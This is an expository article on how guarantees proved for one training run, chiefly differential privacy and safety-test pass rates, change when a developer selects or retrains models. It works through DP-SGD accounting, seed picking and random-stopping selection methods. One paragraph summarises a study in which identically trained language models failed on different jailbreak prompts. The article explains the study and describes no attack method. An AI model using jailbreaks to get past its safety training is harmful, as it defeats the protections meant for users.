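# Selecting one model from many training runs: what happens to guarantees stated for a single run

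## What a guarantee about one training run covers, and what selection changes

Machine-learning developers usually train more than once. A developer might train 20 models on the same data, score each on examples kept out of training (held-out data), and release the one with the best score. Each execution of the training algorithm is a run, each resulting model is a candidate, and the whole process is a selection procedure.

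Many of the guarantees that researchers have proved about machine learning are per-run guarantees, meaning they describe the probabilities of outcomes when the developer runs the training algorithm once. One might limit what a model reveals about any person in the training data, and another might cap at 5% the chance that training returns an unsafe model. A developer who chooses one model from 20 candidates has run the algorithm 20 times, and the probabilities for the released model can be very different from those for a single run.

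Developers commonly train a model several times and keep the best run. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a family of open language models, describes repeating one stage of training with several random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's stream of random draws). Performance varied noticeably with the seed, and the developers kept the best single run at each model size. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats the seed as a hyperparameter, a setting like the learning rate that a developer can tune, and counts trying several seeds and keeping the best among the safe uses of seeds. This is safe for getting a good model, but it becomes a problem when someone applies a guarantee that holds for one run to the selected model.

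### Why two runs differ

Training starts from random initial weights, the numbers that the algorithm adjusts, and works through the data in a random order. Some methods also make other random choices, such as which parts of the network to switch off at each step. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates these algorithmic sources of randomness from differences in hardware and software. It cites earlier experiments in which the algorithmic sources alone made accuracy vary by up to 10.8%, even after the experimenters had dropped the weaker models.

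No single source of randomness accounts for the spread between runs, so fixing one leaves most of the variation in place. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of language models that differed in both initial weights and data order had a standard deviation of 0.0082. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. These estimates are rough because each condition had five models. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found something similar for an image generator whose training also adds random noise to the images. Varying the noise alone reproduced 77% of the usual spread in quality scores, compared with 67% for initial weights alone and 51% for data order alone.

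Runs can also differ in ways that an average score hides. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave billion-parameter language models the same safety training, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of a set of prompts designed to get around that training. Two models built on one pretraining run had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts. When the pretraining runs differed only in their seed, the correlation fell to 0.811, and the most effective attack on one model was also the most effective on the other in only 27% of such pairs. Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware produced a model that agreed with the original barely more than a model from a different seed did. A safety property measured on one candidate is therefore weak evidence about which prompts will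 get past the safety training of another candidate trained the same way.

A per-run guarantee covers all these random draws at once. If training returns an unsafe model with probability at most 5%, then over many hypothetical runs, at most one in 20 would return an unsafe model. Once a run has finished, its model is fixed and is either safe or unsafe. The 5% describes the training process, and it is a reasonable measure of confidence in the model if the developer ran that process once and shipped whatever model it returned.

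### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) shows the distinction in its definition. As the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) stresses, it is a property of an algorithm and not of a dataset. The definition compares how a randomized algorithm A behaves on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one person's record. In the form given by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

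Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, analysts typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics but usually accept values up to 10 for deep learning. A factor of 22,000 is a weak guarantee on its face, but they argue that even a weak formal guarantee has advantages over none.

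Randomized response, an old survey technique, illustrates the definition. In the version given in *A glossary of differential privacy terms*, a respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise lies. With ε of about 1.1, the answer is true 75% of the time, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. The protection comes entirely from the procedure, and a "yes" on the form looks the same whether or not the respondent randomized.

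The term δ allows the bound to fail by a small additive amount. In the worst case, an algorithm could expose a given record outright with probability δ. With n records, the expected number of exposures would be δn, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

The meaning of ε also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. At the same ε, a guarantee that covers replacing a record is roughly twice as strong as one that covers only adding or removing a record. A "record" may be a single training example or everything one user contributed. If each user can contribute 20 examples, an ε of 2 per example implies a weaker guarantee per user, with an ε of 40.

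Two properties make the definition usable in practice. The first is composition. When several private algorithms use the same data and the analyst publishes all their outputs, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. Twenty runs with ε = 1 each therefore have a combined ε of at most 20, though finer accounting often gives a smaller total. The second is immunity to post-processing, which means that further computation on a private output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again.

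DP-SGD, the standard private training method, relies on both. Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights so as to reduce the error), takes a small step, and repeats. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, describe the private version as three changes to this loop:

1. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each example, where ordinary training would average over the batch straight away.
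2. It clips each of these gradients to a maximum length.
3. It adds Gaussian noise as it averages the clipped gradients, and updates the weights with the result.

Clipping limits each example's contribution to the update to the maximum length, and the noise is large enough to mask a contribution of that size. Each update is therefore private, and composition over all the updates gives the ε of the run. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case with a million examples, batches of 5,000 and noise with a standard deviation equal to the clipping length. At δ = 10⁻⁶, one pass over the data has an ε of 0.59 and 100 passes have an ε of 4.62, compared with 59 if the ε of each pass were simply added.

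The 4.62 covers every update within one run. If the developer trains again on the same people's data with a different learning rate, the 4.62 does not cover the new run.

One can also ask how much a particular output reveals. Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy First*, define the ex-post privacy loss of an output o as the largest value, over all neighbouring datasets, of

log( Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D′) = o] ).

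When δ is zero, ε is an upper bound on this quantity for every possible output. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, call a bound "ex-ante" if it is fixed before the run and "ex-post" if it can vary with the result. However, a developer cannot always safely publish the loss computed for the resulting model. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) gives an example in which telling one person their own ex-post loss reveals the fact that the algorithm was protecting.

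Even the ex-post loss depends on how the model was produced, because the formula contains the probability that A produces o. If a selection procedure replaces A, the same weights have a different privacy loss. An observer who knows that the model was selected over 19 others has also learned something about those 19, which were trained on the same data.

### Selection is a different algorithm

Let B be the procedure that runs A on the dataset k times, scores the results and returns one of them. B is itself a randomized algorithm with its own output distribution, so a theorem about A does not automatically hold for B. Papernot and Steinke formalize hyperparameter tuning this way, and remark that in practice people often ignore the privacy loss from tuning entirely. Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers to state whether a reported guarantee covers only a single training run or the tuning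 as well.

Selecting the best of several runs is meant to improve the odds of a high score. By definition, a single run has a 5% chance of scoring in the top 5% of all possible runs. The best of 20 independent runs has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20). *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports experiments that varied only the seeds. The best model found scored substantially higher than the expected result of one trial, and the difference was largest on small datasets.

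Selecting the highest-scoring run can change the risk of problems the score doesn't measure, even though the risk for each run stays the same. Suppose a training algorithm returns an unsafe model 5% of the time, and a developer ships the best of 20 runs. If safety is unrelated to the score, the shipped model is still unsafe 5% of the time. If unsafe models always score higher, perhaps because safe ones give up some performance, the developer ships an unsafe model whenever any of the 20 is unsafe, which happens 64% of the time. If unsafe models always score lower, the developer ships one only when all 20 are unsafe, so the risk is close to zero. For privacy, selecting the best of k runs multiplies ε by k in the worst case.

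### Retraining until a model passes

Other developers train and test one model at a time and ship the first that passes, without comparing candidates. The number of runs is then random, and the procedure can end with nothing to ship. This complicates simple privacy accounting. Ligett and colleagues consider an analyst who repeats an algorithm with privacy loss bound ε′ until its output meets some stopping condition. If there is no maximum number of rounds, adding up the losses gives no finite ε in advance, although an analyst who stops at round k can then report a loss of kε′.

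For a safety or quality test the arithmetic is short. Assume that the tries are independent. Let s be the chance that a run produces a model that passes, and b the chance that it produces a model that is bad and passes anyway, so that b is at most s. The developer stops at the first pass, or gives up after k failures. To ship a bad model on try number i, the developer must first see i − 1 failures, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1), and then get a bad model that passes, which has probability b. Adding this up over all k tries gives

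b + b(1 − s) + … + b(1 − s)^(k−1) = b(1 − (1 − s)^k)/s.

If every model the developer can produce is bad and 5% of them pass by luck, then s and b are both 0.05. The developer ships a bad model with probability 5% when allowed one try, and 64% when allowed up to 20. The test is equally accurate on every model, but more tries mean more chances for a bad model to pass. This example is the worst case for a given b, because the sum is largest when s is as small as possible, which happens when no good model passes.

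The formula gives the chance that the procedure ships a bad model. The chance that a shipped model is bad is a separate quantity. The procedure ships something with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k, and dividing by that leaves b/s, in which k no longer appears. The two come apart when the developer's runs are mostly bad. Say that 99% of runs yield a bad model, and that the test passes 5% of bad models and 90% of good ones:

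| Maximum number of tries | Ships a bad model | Ships a good model | Ships nothing | Chance that a shipped model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 85% |
| 5 | 22% | 4% | 74% | 85% |
| 20 | 59% | 11% | 30% | 85% |
| No limit | 85% | 15% | 0% | 85% |

Retrying makes the developer less likely to ship nothing but doesn't change the last column. Someone who wants to know how often this developer will release a bad model needs the first probability, and someone who already has the released model needs the second, the probability that a released model is bad. Both differ from the test's 5% error rate, which the developer could truthfully quote even if 85% of the models it ships are bad. With the same test and only 10% of runs bad, b/s is about 0.6%, and little retrying is needed because four runs in five pass. The same two probabilities apply whether the test is for errors, unfairness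 or misalignment.

Independence is a strong assumption here, and if it fails, the chance of shipping a bad model can be lower or higher. If a developer tests every candidate on the same held-out data, the verdicts may be correlated. In the extreme case, every bad model would pass on the same 5% of possible held-out samples and fail on the rest, so a developer with only bad models would ship one with probability 5%, however many times it retrained. If a developer instead adjusts the training after each failure based on what the test penalizes, the chance that a bad model passes can rise from one try to the next, and the chance of shipping one within 20 tries may exceed 64%.

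## Publishing the best of a fixed number of private training runs

A developer who trains ten models with DP-SGD and publishes all of them can bound the total privacy loss by adding up the ε values of the ten runs. In the worst case, publishing only the best model is no safer, even though nobody outside sees the other nine. The best of k runs, each with a privacy loss bound of ε, can have a privacy loss of kε. Liu and Talwar (2018) gave an example in an appendix to *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, and Papernot and Steinke later built a similar one from randomized response.

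### A counterexample with two outcomes

Suppose a training run produces either a good model or a bad one, where "bad" means a low score. On a dataset D, a run is bad with probability 0.25. On a neighbouring dataset D′, it is bad with probability 0.412, which is e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as high. The probabilities of a good model are 0.75 and 0.588, which differ by a smaller factor. A single run therefore has ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and seeing one bad model is only weak evidence that the dataset was D′.

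Now the developer trains ten times and publishes the best model. That model is bad only if all ten runs were bad, which has probability 0.25^10 on D (about one in a million) and 0.412^10 on D′ (about one in 7,000). The ratio is e^5, or about 148, so the ε of the whole procedure is at least 5, which is also the upper bound given by composition.

Keeping the other nine results secret doesn't help here, because if the best of the ten is bad, the other nine must be bad too. Each of the ten bad results multiplies the evidence for D′ by 1.65. If the best result is good, it reveals almost nothing, since at least one of ten runs is nearly certain to be good on either dataset. But when δ is zero, differential privacy must hold for every possible outcome, however unlikely, so the one-in-7,000 case in which all ten are bad determines ε.

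The example proves that nobody can derive a total below kε from the per-run ε alone. A developer who wants to report a smaller number must either make a further argument about the algorithm or change the procedure. The example doesn't prove that the best of ten DP-SGD models leaks ten times as much as one, since DP-SGD is not a weighted coin and few developers would publish a model after ten bad runs. Papernot and Steinke consider the counterexample brittle because drawing the number of runs at random, instead of fixing it at ten, is enough to avoid the problem.

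### Allowing a small δ

This particular example gets weaker as the number of runs grows, because the revealing event becomes rare enough for a small δ to cover. With ten runs and δ = 10⁻⁵, the event's probability on D′ is 14 times as large as δ, so allowing for δ only lowers ε from 5 to 4.9. With 20 runs, all of them are bad on D′ about once in 50 million attempts. The same δ easily covers that, and the published model then reveals almost nothing about which dataset the developer used.

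Other examples don't, including one in which Liu and Talwar adjust the probabilities to whatever δ the developer has chosen. Each of k runs on D gets a high score with probability ln(1/δ)/k, so the chance that no run does is about δ, however many runs there are. On D′, each run is less likely to get a high score by a factor of e^ε, and the chance that none does is much larger than δ. Liu and Talwar put the resulting privacy loss at roughly ε·ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, calculating the loss from the probabilities for a large k gives about 5.4, which is 11 times the bound for a single run.

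Papernot and Steinke also show that the revealing event need not be rare. If a run is bad with probability 0.905 on one dataset and 0.549 on its neighbour, the chance that all ten runs are bad is 37% on the first dataset and 0.25% on the second. The ratio is again e^5. However, a good model is now 4.7 times as likely on the second dataset as on the first, so the single-run ε is about 1.6 rather than 0.5, and selection roughly triples it.

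When δ is above zero, however, there is a limit on how much the privacy guarantee can weaken. When several private algorithms use the same data, the privacy loss from each depends on its random draws. Some outcomes are more likely under D and others under D′, so the losses partly cancel, and the total usually grows more like √k than like k. By the advanced composition theorem, k runs with a bound of ε each have a combined ε on the order of ε·√(k·ln(1/δ)), if a small δ is allowed. Publishing only the winner is post-processing, so the same limit applies to it.

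The logarithm matters when k is small. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so even without the theorem's constants, √(13.8k) is smaller than k only when k is at least 14. For ten runs of the coin-like algorithm, plain addition gives the better bound.

For DP-SGD the saving comes sooner, because its noise is Gaussian and the ε of a single run already includes an allowance for δ. A common way to account for Gaussian noise uses a quantity ρ that adds up over runs and converts to an ε of ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)). If one run has a ρ of 0.1, its ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is about 2.5. Ten runs have a ρ of 1 and an ε of about 8.4, which is 3.4 times as much as for one run, compared with ten times under plain addition. This treatment of DP-SGD is approximate, but it shows roughly how much ε grows under ordinary accounting when a developer trains a fixed number of times.

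None of this determines the exact privacy loss from publishing the best of k runs when δ is above zero. Papernot and Steinke point out that it is easy to prove that plain addition is tight but much harder to prove this for advanced composition, so their counterexample doesn't carry over directly.

A developer can also start with a fixed total ε and divide it among the runs. If the total is 5 and the ε values of ten runs are simply added, each run gets only 0.5 and needs more noise. Liu and Talwar note that splitting the budget this way often makes the models significantly worse. The developer then has to choose among ten poor models, and might have done better with one run at the full budget and a reasonable guess at the learning rate.

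### Tuning without privacy, then training once with it

Developers often try to avoid the added privacy loss from selection by tuning without any privacy protection, using the best settings for a single DP-SGD run, and reporting the ε of that run. They keep only the final model, which is private, and a few numbers from the tuning, such as a learning rate and a batch size.

Papernot and Steinke showed with an example that the choice of even one hyperparameter can leak information about the training data. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. Its only hyperparameter was a weight that sets how heavily training penalizes points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. They drew 40 points from two bell-shaped clusters, tried a range of weights, and recorded the accuracy on the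 training data. Then they added eight outliers to one of the classes and repeated the search. The best weight was about 8 with the outliers, but without them, raising the weight only lowered accuracy. Anyone who knew the chosen weight could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data.

The differential privacy guarantee covers a change of only one record at a time, and here there are eight outliers among 48 points. The search prefers one weight without the outliers and another with them, so if they are added one by one, at some step a single record must change its choice. If the search is deterministic and the developer publishes the chosen weight, an observer can distinguish the datasets before and after that step with certainty, so the procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε.

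The final run's ε doesn't cover what the choice of settings reveals about the data, because its proof compares training on D with training on D′ under the same settings. If the developer chose the settings by looking at the data, training on D might use one learning rate and training on D′ another, and the proof doesn't apply to that comparison. The noise in the final run can't hide the choice either, since the developer chose the settings before adding any of it.

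How much this matters in practice is debatable. Papernot and Steinke describe hyperparameters as a narrow channel. For example, a choice among 20 learning rates can carry at most 4.3 bits of information. In a dataset of a million people, one person will rarely change which learning rate is selected. It is therefore reasonable to expect little leakage about typical people in typical datasets, but a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold for everyone, including an outlier whose record does change the selection. Experiments are needed to measure how much an attacker can actually learn from tuned settings.

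Besides the risk of leakage, tuning without privacy may select settings that are wrong for DP-SGD. Papernot and Steinke cite earlier work in which the best activation function, the nonlinear step between a network's layers, could differ when training was private. Tuning with DP-SGD finds settings that suit the noise, and because every tuning run is then private, composition limits what the chosen settings can reveal. Tuning on public data does not weaken the privacy guarantee, provided that the data contains nothing from the people the guarantee is meant to protect.

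### Choosing the random seed

Under DP-SGD, the seed determines the noise that protects people's data, so picking the best seed means choosing the noise, even though every candidate has the same settings.

The privacy guarantee depends on whether the seed stays secret. If the developer tries k secret seeds and publishes only the best model, this is the fixed-k procedure again, and ε can be up to k times the figure for one run. Publishing the seed as well is far worse, because an observer can then generate the same noise and subtract it. Once the seed is fixed, training is a deterministic function of the data, so if D and D′ lead to different models, the model reveals which dataset was used and no finite ε holds. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, conclude that the seed must be truly random, and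 that fixing it, or selecting it by any criterion an attacker knows or can replicate, breaks the guarantee. Publishing seeds so that others can reproduce the results, which researchers otherwise encourage, therefore conflicts with privacy.

The temptation to pick a seed is stronger in private training, because the added noise makes the results vary more. Bao and Bindschaedler trained an image classifier from scratch with 500 different seeds, at several levels of privacy, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

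| Privacy level | Average accuracy | Best seed | Gap between best and worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 77.56% | 79.64% | 3.61 points |
| ε = 8 | 66.56% | 68.61% | 4.49 points |
| ε = 4 | 60.20% | 63.47% | 5.57 points |
| ε = 1 | 42.45% | 45.69% | 5.49 points |

The gaps were much smaller when they instead fine-tuned a model already trained on other images, but privacy still widened them, from 0.16 points without privacy to 1.22 points at ε = 0.5.

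The table also suggests that seed picking is a poor use of a privacy budget. At ε = 4, the best of 500 seeds beat the average by 3.3 points, but this gain looks attractive only if the developer leaves the privacy loss from seed picking out of the reported ε. Plain addition puts the ε of publishing that model at 2,000, and growth in proportion to √k would still put it near 90. Running the algorithm once at ε = 8 gave an average of 66.56%, better than the best of all 500 seeds at ε = 4. A developer willing to accept the combined ε of two runs at ε = 4 would therefore do better with one less noisy run at ε = 8.

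Selection can also mislead other researchers. Bao and Bindschaedler used their fine-tuning results to simulate someone who picks favourable seeds to claim a better training method. In each simulation they drew ten of the 500 runs, presented the best three as the "new method", and compared them with three runs drawn at random as the baseline. Both sets came from the same method, so any apparent improvement was false. A paired t-test, a standard test for differences between matched results, showed the new method as better in 141 of 1,000 simulations without privacy and in 191 at ε = 0.5. They would expect about 50 if the seeds had not been selected for their results. A looser rule counts the new method as better if its average minus one standard deviation exceeds the baseline's average plus one standard deviation. It wrongly favoured the new method in 345 simulations without privacy and 402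 at ε = 0.5.

Most of that problem also exists in training without privacy, and the noise added for privacy makes it moderately worse. Bao and Bindschaedler stress that they are not accusing anyone of picking seeds.

### What developers report about tuning

In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues asked developers to say whether a reported ε includes tuning. Where accounting for tuning in full is prohibitive, Papernot and Steinke suggest the compromise of reporting two values of ε, one for the training algorithm and one for the whole procedure. A reader could then see how much the search added to ε, and compare training algorithms separately from the effort that went into tuning them.

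Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran the methods of 11 papers, dated 2020 to 2024, that claimed record results in private image classification. They marked eight of the 11 as not accounting for the hyperparameter search. The other three included an earlier paper by Bao and colleagues. The sample is small and was chosen for its record claims, so it can't give a rate for the whole field. But an uncounted search matters most when papers claim records. If one paper tries 100 settings and another tries five, and both report the ε of a single run, a comparison at "equal privacy" partly measures how much each team searched. During the replication, Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a new record, 97.34% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, by using a strong pretrained model and tuning some hyperparameters. They argue that this record is not a meaningful improvement. Their proposed checklist for future papers includes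 accounting for the search, though they expect this to lower the accuracy that papers can report.

Some recent papers account for the privacy lost to tuning. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) first presents an algorithm that tries every setting on a grid, but notes that this would significantly degrade privacy when there are several hyperparameters to tune. Three hyperparameters with ten values each already require 1,000 runs. For larger searches, the paper therefore uses a random number of runs and proves a privacy guarantee that includes the tuning.

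*Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026), which concerns models that keep adjusting to the data they meet in use, gives a separate estimate of the privacy loss from tuning. It divides this into the loss from training the candidates and the loss from scoring them. Scoring also causes privacy loss if the scores come from private data, but the paper estimates that adding a little noise to each accuracy figure keeps this to an ε of about 0.001, compared with 1 for each training run. Nearly all of the loss comes from training the k candidates. The paper estimates that this grows with √k under ordinary composition, but can be as low as two to three times the loss from one run under private selection methods. On those estimates, a developer with four candidates gains little from private selection, while one with 25 would reduce the loss from five times that of a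 single run to two or three times.

A different approach is to make the search smaller. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, tune the learning rate on a small model and derive rules for carrying it over to a large one. The usual rules fail under DP-SGD because the noise grows relative to the gradient as the network gets wider. Their rules keep this ratio the same in both models. In their experiments, the transferred learning rates matched or beat rates tuned separately for each model.

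This saves a great deal of computing, but training a small model on private data still uses up privacy. The ε of a DP-SGD run depends on the noise, the batches and the number of steps, not on the size of the model. If the developer tunes the small model on the same people's data, those runs add to the total privacy loss like any others. The method may still reduce the search's privacy loss. With the same batch size and clipping, a narrower model needs more noise to reach the same ratio, so each tuning run would have a smaller ε than a run with the large model's noise level.

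One released example is Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier Google model. In their technical report, *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They acknowledge that this guarantee is limited because a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and repeated sequences are treated as separate records.

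To predict how well a private model would perform at different sizes and noise levels, they also trained seven models for each configuration, each with a different learning rate, and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the best rate. They used five further runs per configuration to predict the effect of longer training. These predictions, along with the computing budget, guided the final choice of batch size and number of steps. The report does not state the privacy loss from the exploratory runs or identify the data they used.

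That leaves it unclear what the ε of 2.0 covers. If the exploratory runs used public text with no connection to the people in the training data, the search added no privacy loss and the guarantee covers the whole procedure. If they used the private training mixture, the guarantee covers the final run but not whatever the search revealed through the chosen settings. That leak would probably be tiny, since only a few settings passed from the search to the final run, and one sequence among trillions of tokens would hardly move a fitted curve. But a formal guarantee is meant to make such judgements about likely effects unnecessary. *VaultGemma* could have largely resolved this by stating which data the exploratory runs used.

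## Making the number of private runs random

The worst-case loss of kε arises because the developer fixes the number of runs, k, in advance. Liu and Talwar's paper also offers a remedy, which is to stop the search after a random number of runs. If each run has a privacy loss bound of ε with δ = 0, the developer can then publish the winning model with a total privacy loss bound of 2ε or 3ε, however many runs the search takes.

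Older methods of private selection could not guarantee privacy when choosing among trained models. They typically add noise to each candidate's score and take the highest, which protects people only if one person's data barely changes any score, and nobody can guarantee that for a neural network's accuracy. Liu and Talwar instead assume only that each training run is itself differentially private.

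### Retraining until a score passes

The simpler of their two algorithms needs a threshold, a score that the developer considers good enough. The developer then repeats three steps:

1. Draw one hyperparameter setting at random from a fixed list.
2. Train a model privately with that setting and score it.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, publish the model and stop. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

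Here a run means steps 1 and 2 together. The random draw doesn't use the data, so if training has a bound of ε under every setting, the run has the same bound.

The proof that the whole procedure has a bound of 2ε takes a few lines. Let q be the probability that one run on dataset D produces a particular model x that passes, and let p be the probability that a run passes at all. The developer publishes x on attempt j if the first j − 1 attempts fail and the next produces x, which has probability (1 − p)^(j−1)·q. Adding this up over all j gives q/p. On the neighbouring dataset D′ the same reasoning gives q′/p′, so the ratio of the two probabilities is

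(q/q′) · (p′/p) ≤ e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε).

Both fractions compare the probabilities of a single run's outcomes, so each is at most e^ε. As with a safety test that has no limit on retries, the number of attempts no longer appears in the formula, so a search that takes 500 attempts has the same bound as one that takes two.

The proof covers an observer who sees only the published model, so the rejected models, their scores and the number of attempts must all stay secret. In the example with a good and a bad outcome, a run is bad with probability 0.25 on D and 0.412 on D′. If the developer retrains until a model is good, the published model is good on either dataset and reveals nothing about which one was used. But if the developer also mentions that ten attempts failed first, those failures are again 148 times as likely on D′ as on D. A training log, a computing bill or the time the search took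 could also reveal the number of failed attempts.

The loop might also never end, if no setting can reach the threshold. Giving up after a fixed number of failures, such as 20, would bring the old problem back, because publishing nothing would reveal that all 20 runs had failed. Liu and Talwar instead have the developer give up with a small probability γ after each failure. Ending with nothing could then follow any number of failures, and its probability also changes by at most a factor of e^(2ε).

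With the coin in place, a high limit on attempts weakens the privacy guarantee only slightly. For γ = 0.01, a limit of 300 attempts raises the bound from 2ε to at most 2ε + 0.1. If one run in ten passes, such a search ends without a passing run about 8% of the time.

The developer must also not lower the threshold when no run passes. Liu and Talwar analyse a version of the algorithm that lowers it at random times, and show that trying R thresholds can multiply the privacy loss by R. In their example, each run scores either 0 or 1. The search can publish a model that scored 0 only after failing at every threshold above 0, and each failure reveals more about the data.

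An official release of Israeli birth records used the threshold version. This version suits such cases, where the publisher can state in advance what counts as acceptable.

### Keeping the best of a random number of runs

A developer tuning a new model often doesn't know what score to require. For this case, Liu and Talwar drop the score threshold but keep the random stopping rule. After each run, the developer stops with probability γ and, on stopping, publishes the best model so far. The number of runs therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/γ.

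The bound is now 3ε, for a similar reason. Let q again be the probability that one run produces the model x, and let a be the probability that it produces something better. Adding up over every possible number of runs, the probability of publishing x is

γq / [(γ + (1 − γ)a) · (γ + (1 − γ)(a + q))].

The formula contains three probabilities that depend on the data: producing x, producing something better than x, and producing something at least as good as x. Moving from D to D′ changes each by at most a factor of e^ε, and γ doesn't change. The expression therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(3ε).

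In the two-outcome example, suppose the developer stops after each run with probability 0.1, so the expected number of runs is still ten. The best model is now bad with probability 3.2% on D and 6.6% on D′. The ratio is about 2.03, compared with 148 for a fixed ten runs. The ε of the procedure falls from 5 to 0.71, which is close to the 0.5 of a single run.

A bad result is now far more common, but an observer learns far less from it because the most likely explanation is that the search was short. Given a bad result, the expected number of runs is 1.3 if the dataset was D and 1.6 if it was D′, so the observer has evidence from only one or two bad runs.

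Privacy here therefore depends on the possibility of a short search. If the search always includes at least m runs, a bad result means that at least m runs were bad, and the whole search's privacy parameter in this example is again at least mε. Starting over because the first search was disappointingly short also weakens the privacy guarantee, since the privacy losses of the two searches add up. Setting a maximum number of runs is much less of a problem, provided that the search rarely reaches it.

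Uncertainty about the number of runs also hides the difference between datasets when the result is good. A run on D yields a good model 75% of the time, compared with 59% on D′, so eight runs on D produce about as many good models as ten runs on D′. An observer who can't tell eight runs from ten therefore can't easily tell the datasets apart. *Generalized Private Selection and Testing with High Confidence* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) bases its proof on this kind of matching. In its version, the developer draws a hidden probability at random and carries out each planned run only with that probability. The proof pairs each search on D with a search on D′ that has a slightly different hidden probability.

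Their result shows that the 3ε bound doesn't require the geometric distribution. It also holds in a case of their algorithm where every number of runs from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is 20, the ratio in the two-outcome example is 2.1, nearly the same as for the geometric distribution.

Some algorithms lose more privacy than the two-outcome one. Suppose a run yields an excellent model 10% of the time on D and 6.1% on D′, one particular middling model 0.1% of the time on D and 0.165% on D′, and a poor model otherwise. A single run again has ε = 0.5. If the developer publishes the middling model, the observer learns that some run produced it and that no run produced an excellent one, both of which are more likely on D′. The total privacy loss from this outcome is 1.37 with 100 expected runs and 1.47 with 1,000, which is almost the full 3ε of 1.5.

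The random stopping time also makes the search less reliable. With γ = 0.01, the developer does 100 runs on average, but in about 8% of searches no run is in the top 10% of possible results. With exactly 100 runs, that would happen in about one in 38,000 searches.

### Choosing a distribution for the number of runs

Papernot and Steinke asked which distributions work, and answered with a formula that covers all of them. It uses the probability generating function of the number of runs K,

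f(x) = E[x^K],

which has a simple meaning here. If each run is bad with probability x, then f(x) is the probability that all of the runs are bad. For exactly k runs it is x^k.

The search publishes a model y when at least one run produces y and no run produces anything better. If a run gives something worse than y with probability w, and y with probability q, the probability of publishing y is f(w + q) − f(w). This equals q multiplied by the average slope of f between w and w + q. The privacy loss therefore has two parts: the change in q, which contributes at most ε, and the change in the slope of f. A distribution for the number of runs is good for privacy if the slope of f barely changes when one person's data changes.

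With a fixed k the slope is k·x^(k−1). A change in x by a factor of e^ε changes this by e^((k−1)ε), and adding the ε for q gives the familiar kε. Papernot and Steinke looked for a function whose slope is less sensitive, and worked backwards from it to a distribution. The slope they chose is proportional to

(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − x))^(−(1+η)).

Here 1 − x is the probability that a run does better, which changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The slope then changes by a factor of at most e^((1+η)ε), and the total privacy loss is (2 + η)ε.

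The distribution with this property is the truncated negative binomial. It always includes at least one run, and k + 1 runs are (1 − γ)(k + η)/(k + 1) times as likely as k runs. The parameter η, which must be above −1, sets the shape. For a given η, a smaller γ means more runs on average.

- With η = 1 the factor is always 1 − γ. This is the geometric distribution, and the bound is Liu and Talwar's 3ε.
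- With η = 0 the probability of k runs is proportional to (1 − γ)^k/k. This is the logarithmic distribution, and the bound is 2ε.
- As η grows while the mean stays fixed, the distribution approaches the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events. The bound (2 + η)ε becomes useless in this limit, so the Poisson case needs a separate analysis.

The table compares four choices, each with a mean of ten runs. The ratios are for the two-outcome example, and the percentile is the average rank of the published model among all the models a single run could produce. A single run has a ratio of 1.65 and an average percentile of 50.

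| Number of runs | Bound when δ = 0 | Ratio in the example | Chance of exactly one run | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten | 10ε | 148 | 0% | 91 |
| Poisson | Grows with the mean | 5.1 | 0.05% | 90 |
| Geometric | 3ε | 2.03 | 10% | 83 |
| Logarithmic | 2ε | 1.84 | 27% | 75 |

The number of runs, if drawn from a Poisson distribution, can be zero, in which case the developer publishes a default model chosen without using the data. The table counts that model as bad.

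The distributions with the lowest ratios give better privacy but a worse model on average, because they produce more very short searches. A developer can compensate by raising the expected number of runs. For the geometric and logarithmic distributions, this does not weaken the privacy guarantee when δ = 0, but it takes more computing time.

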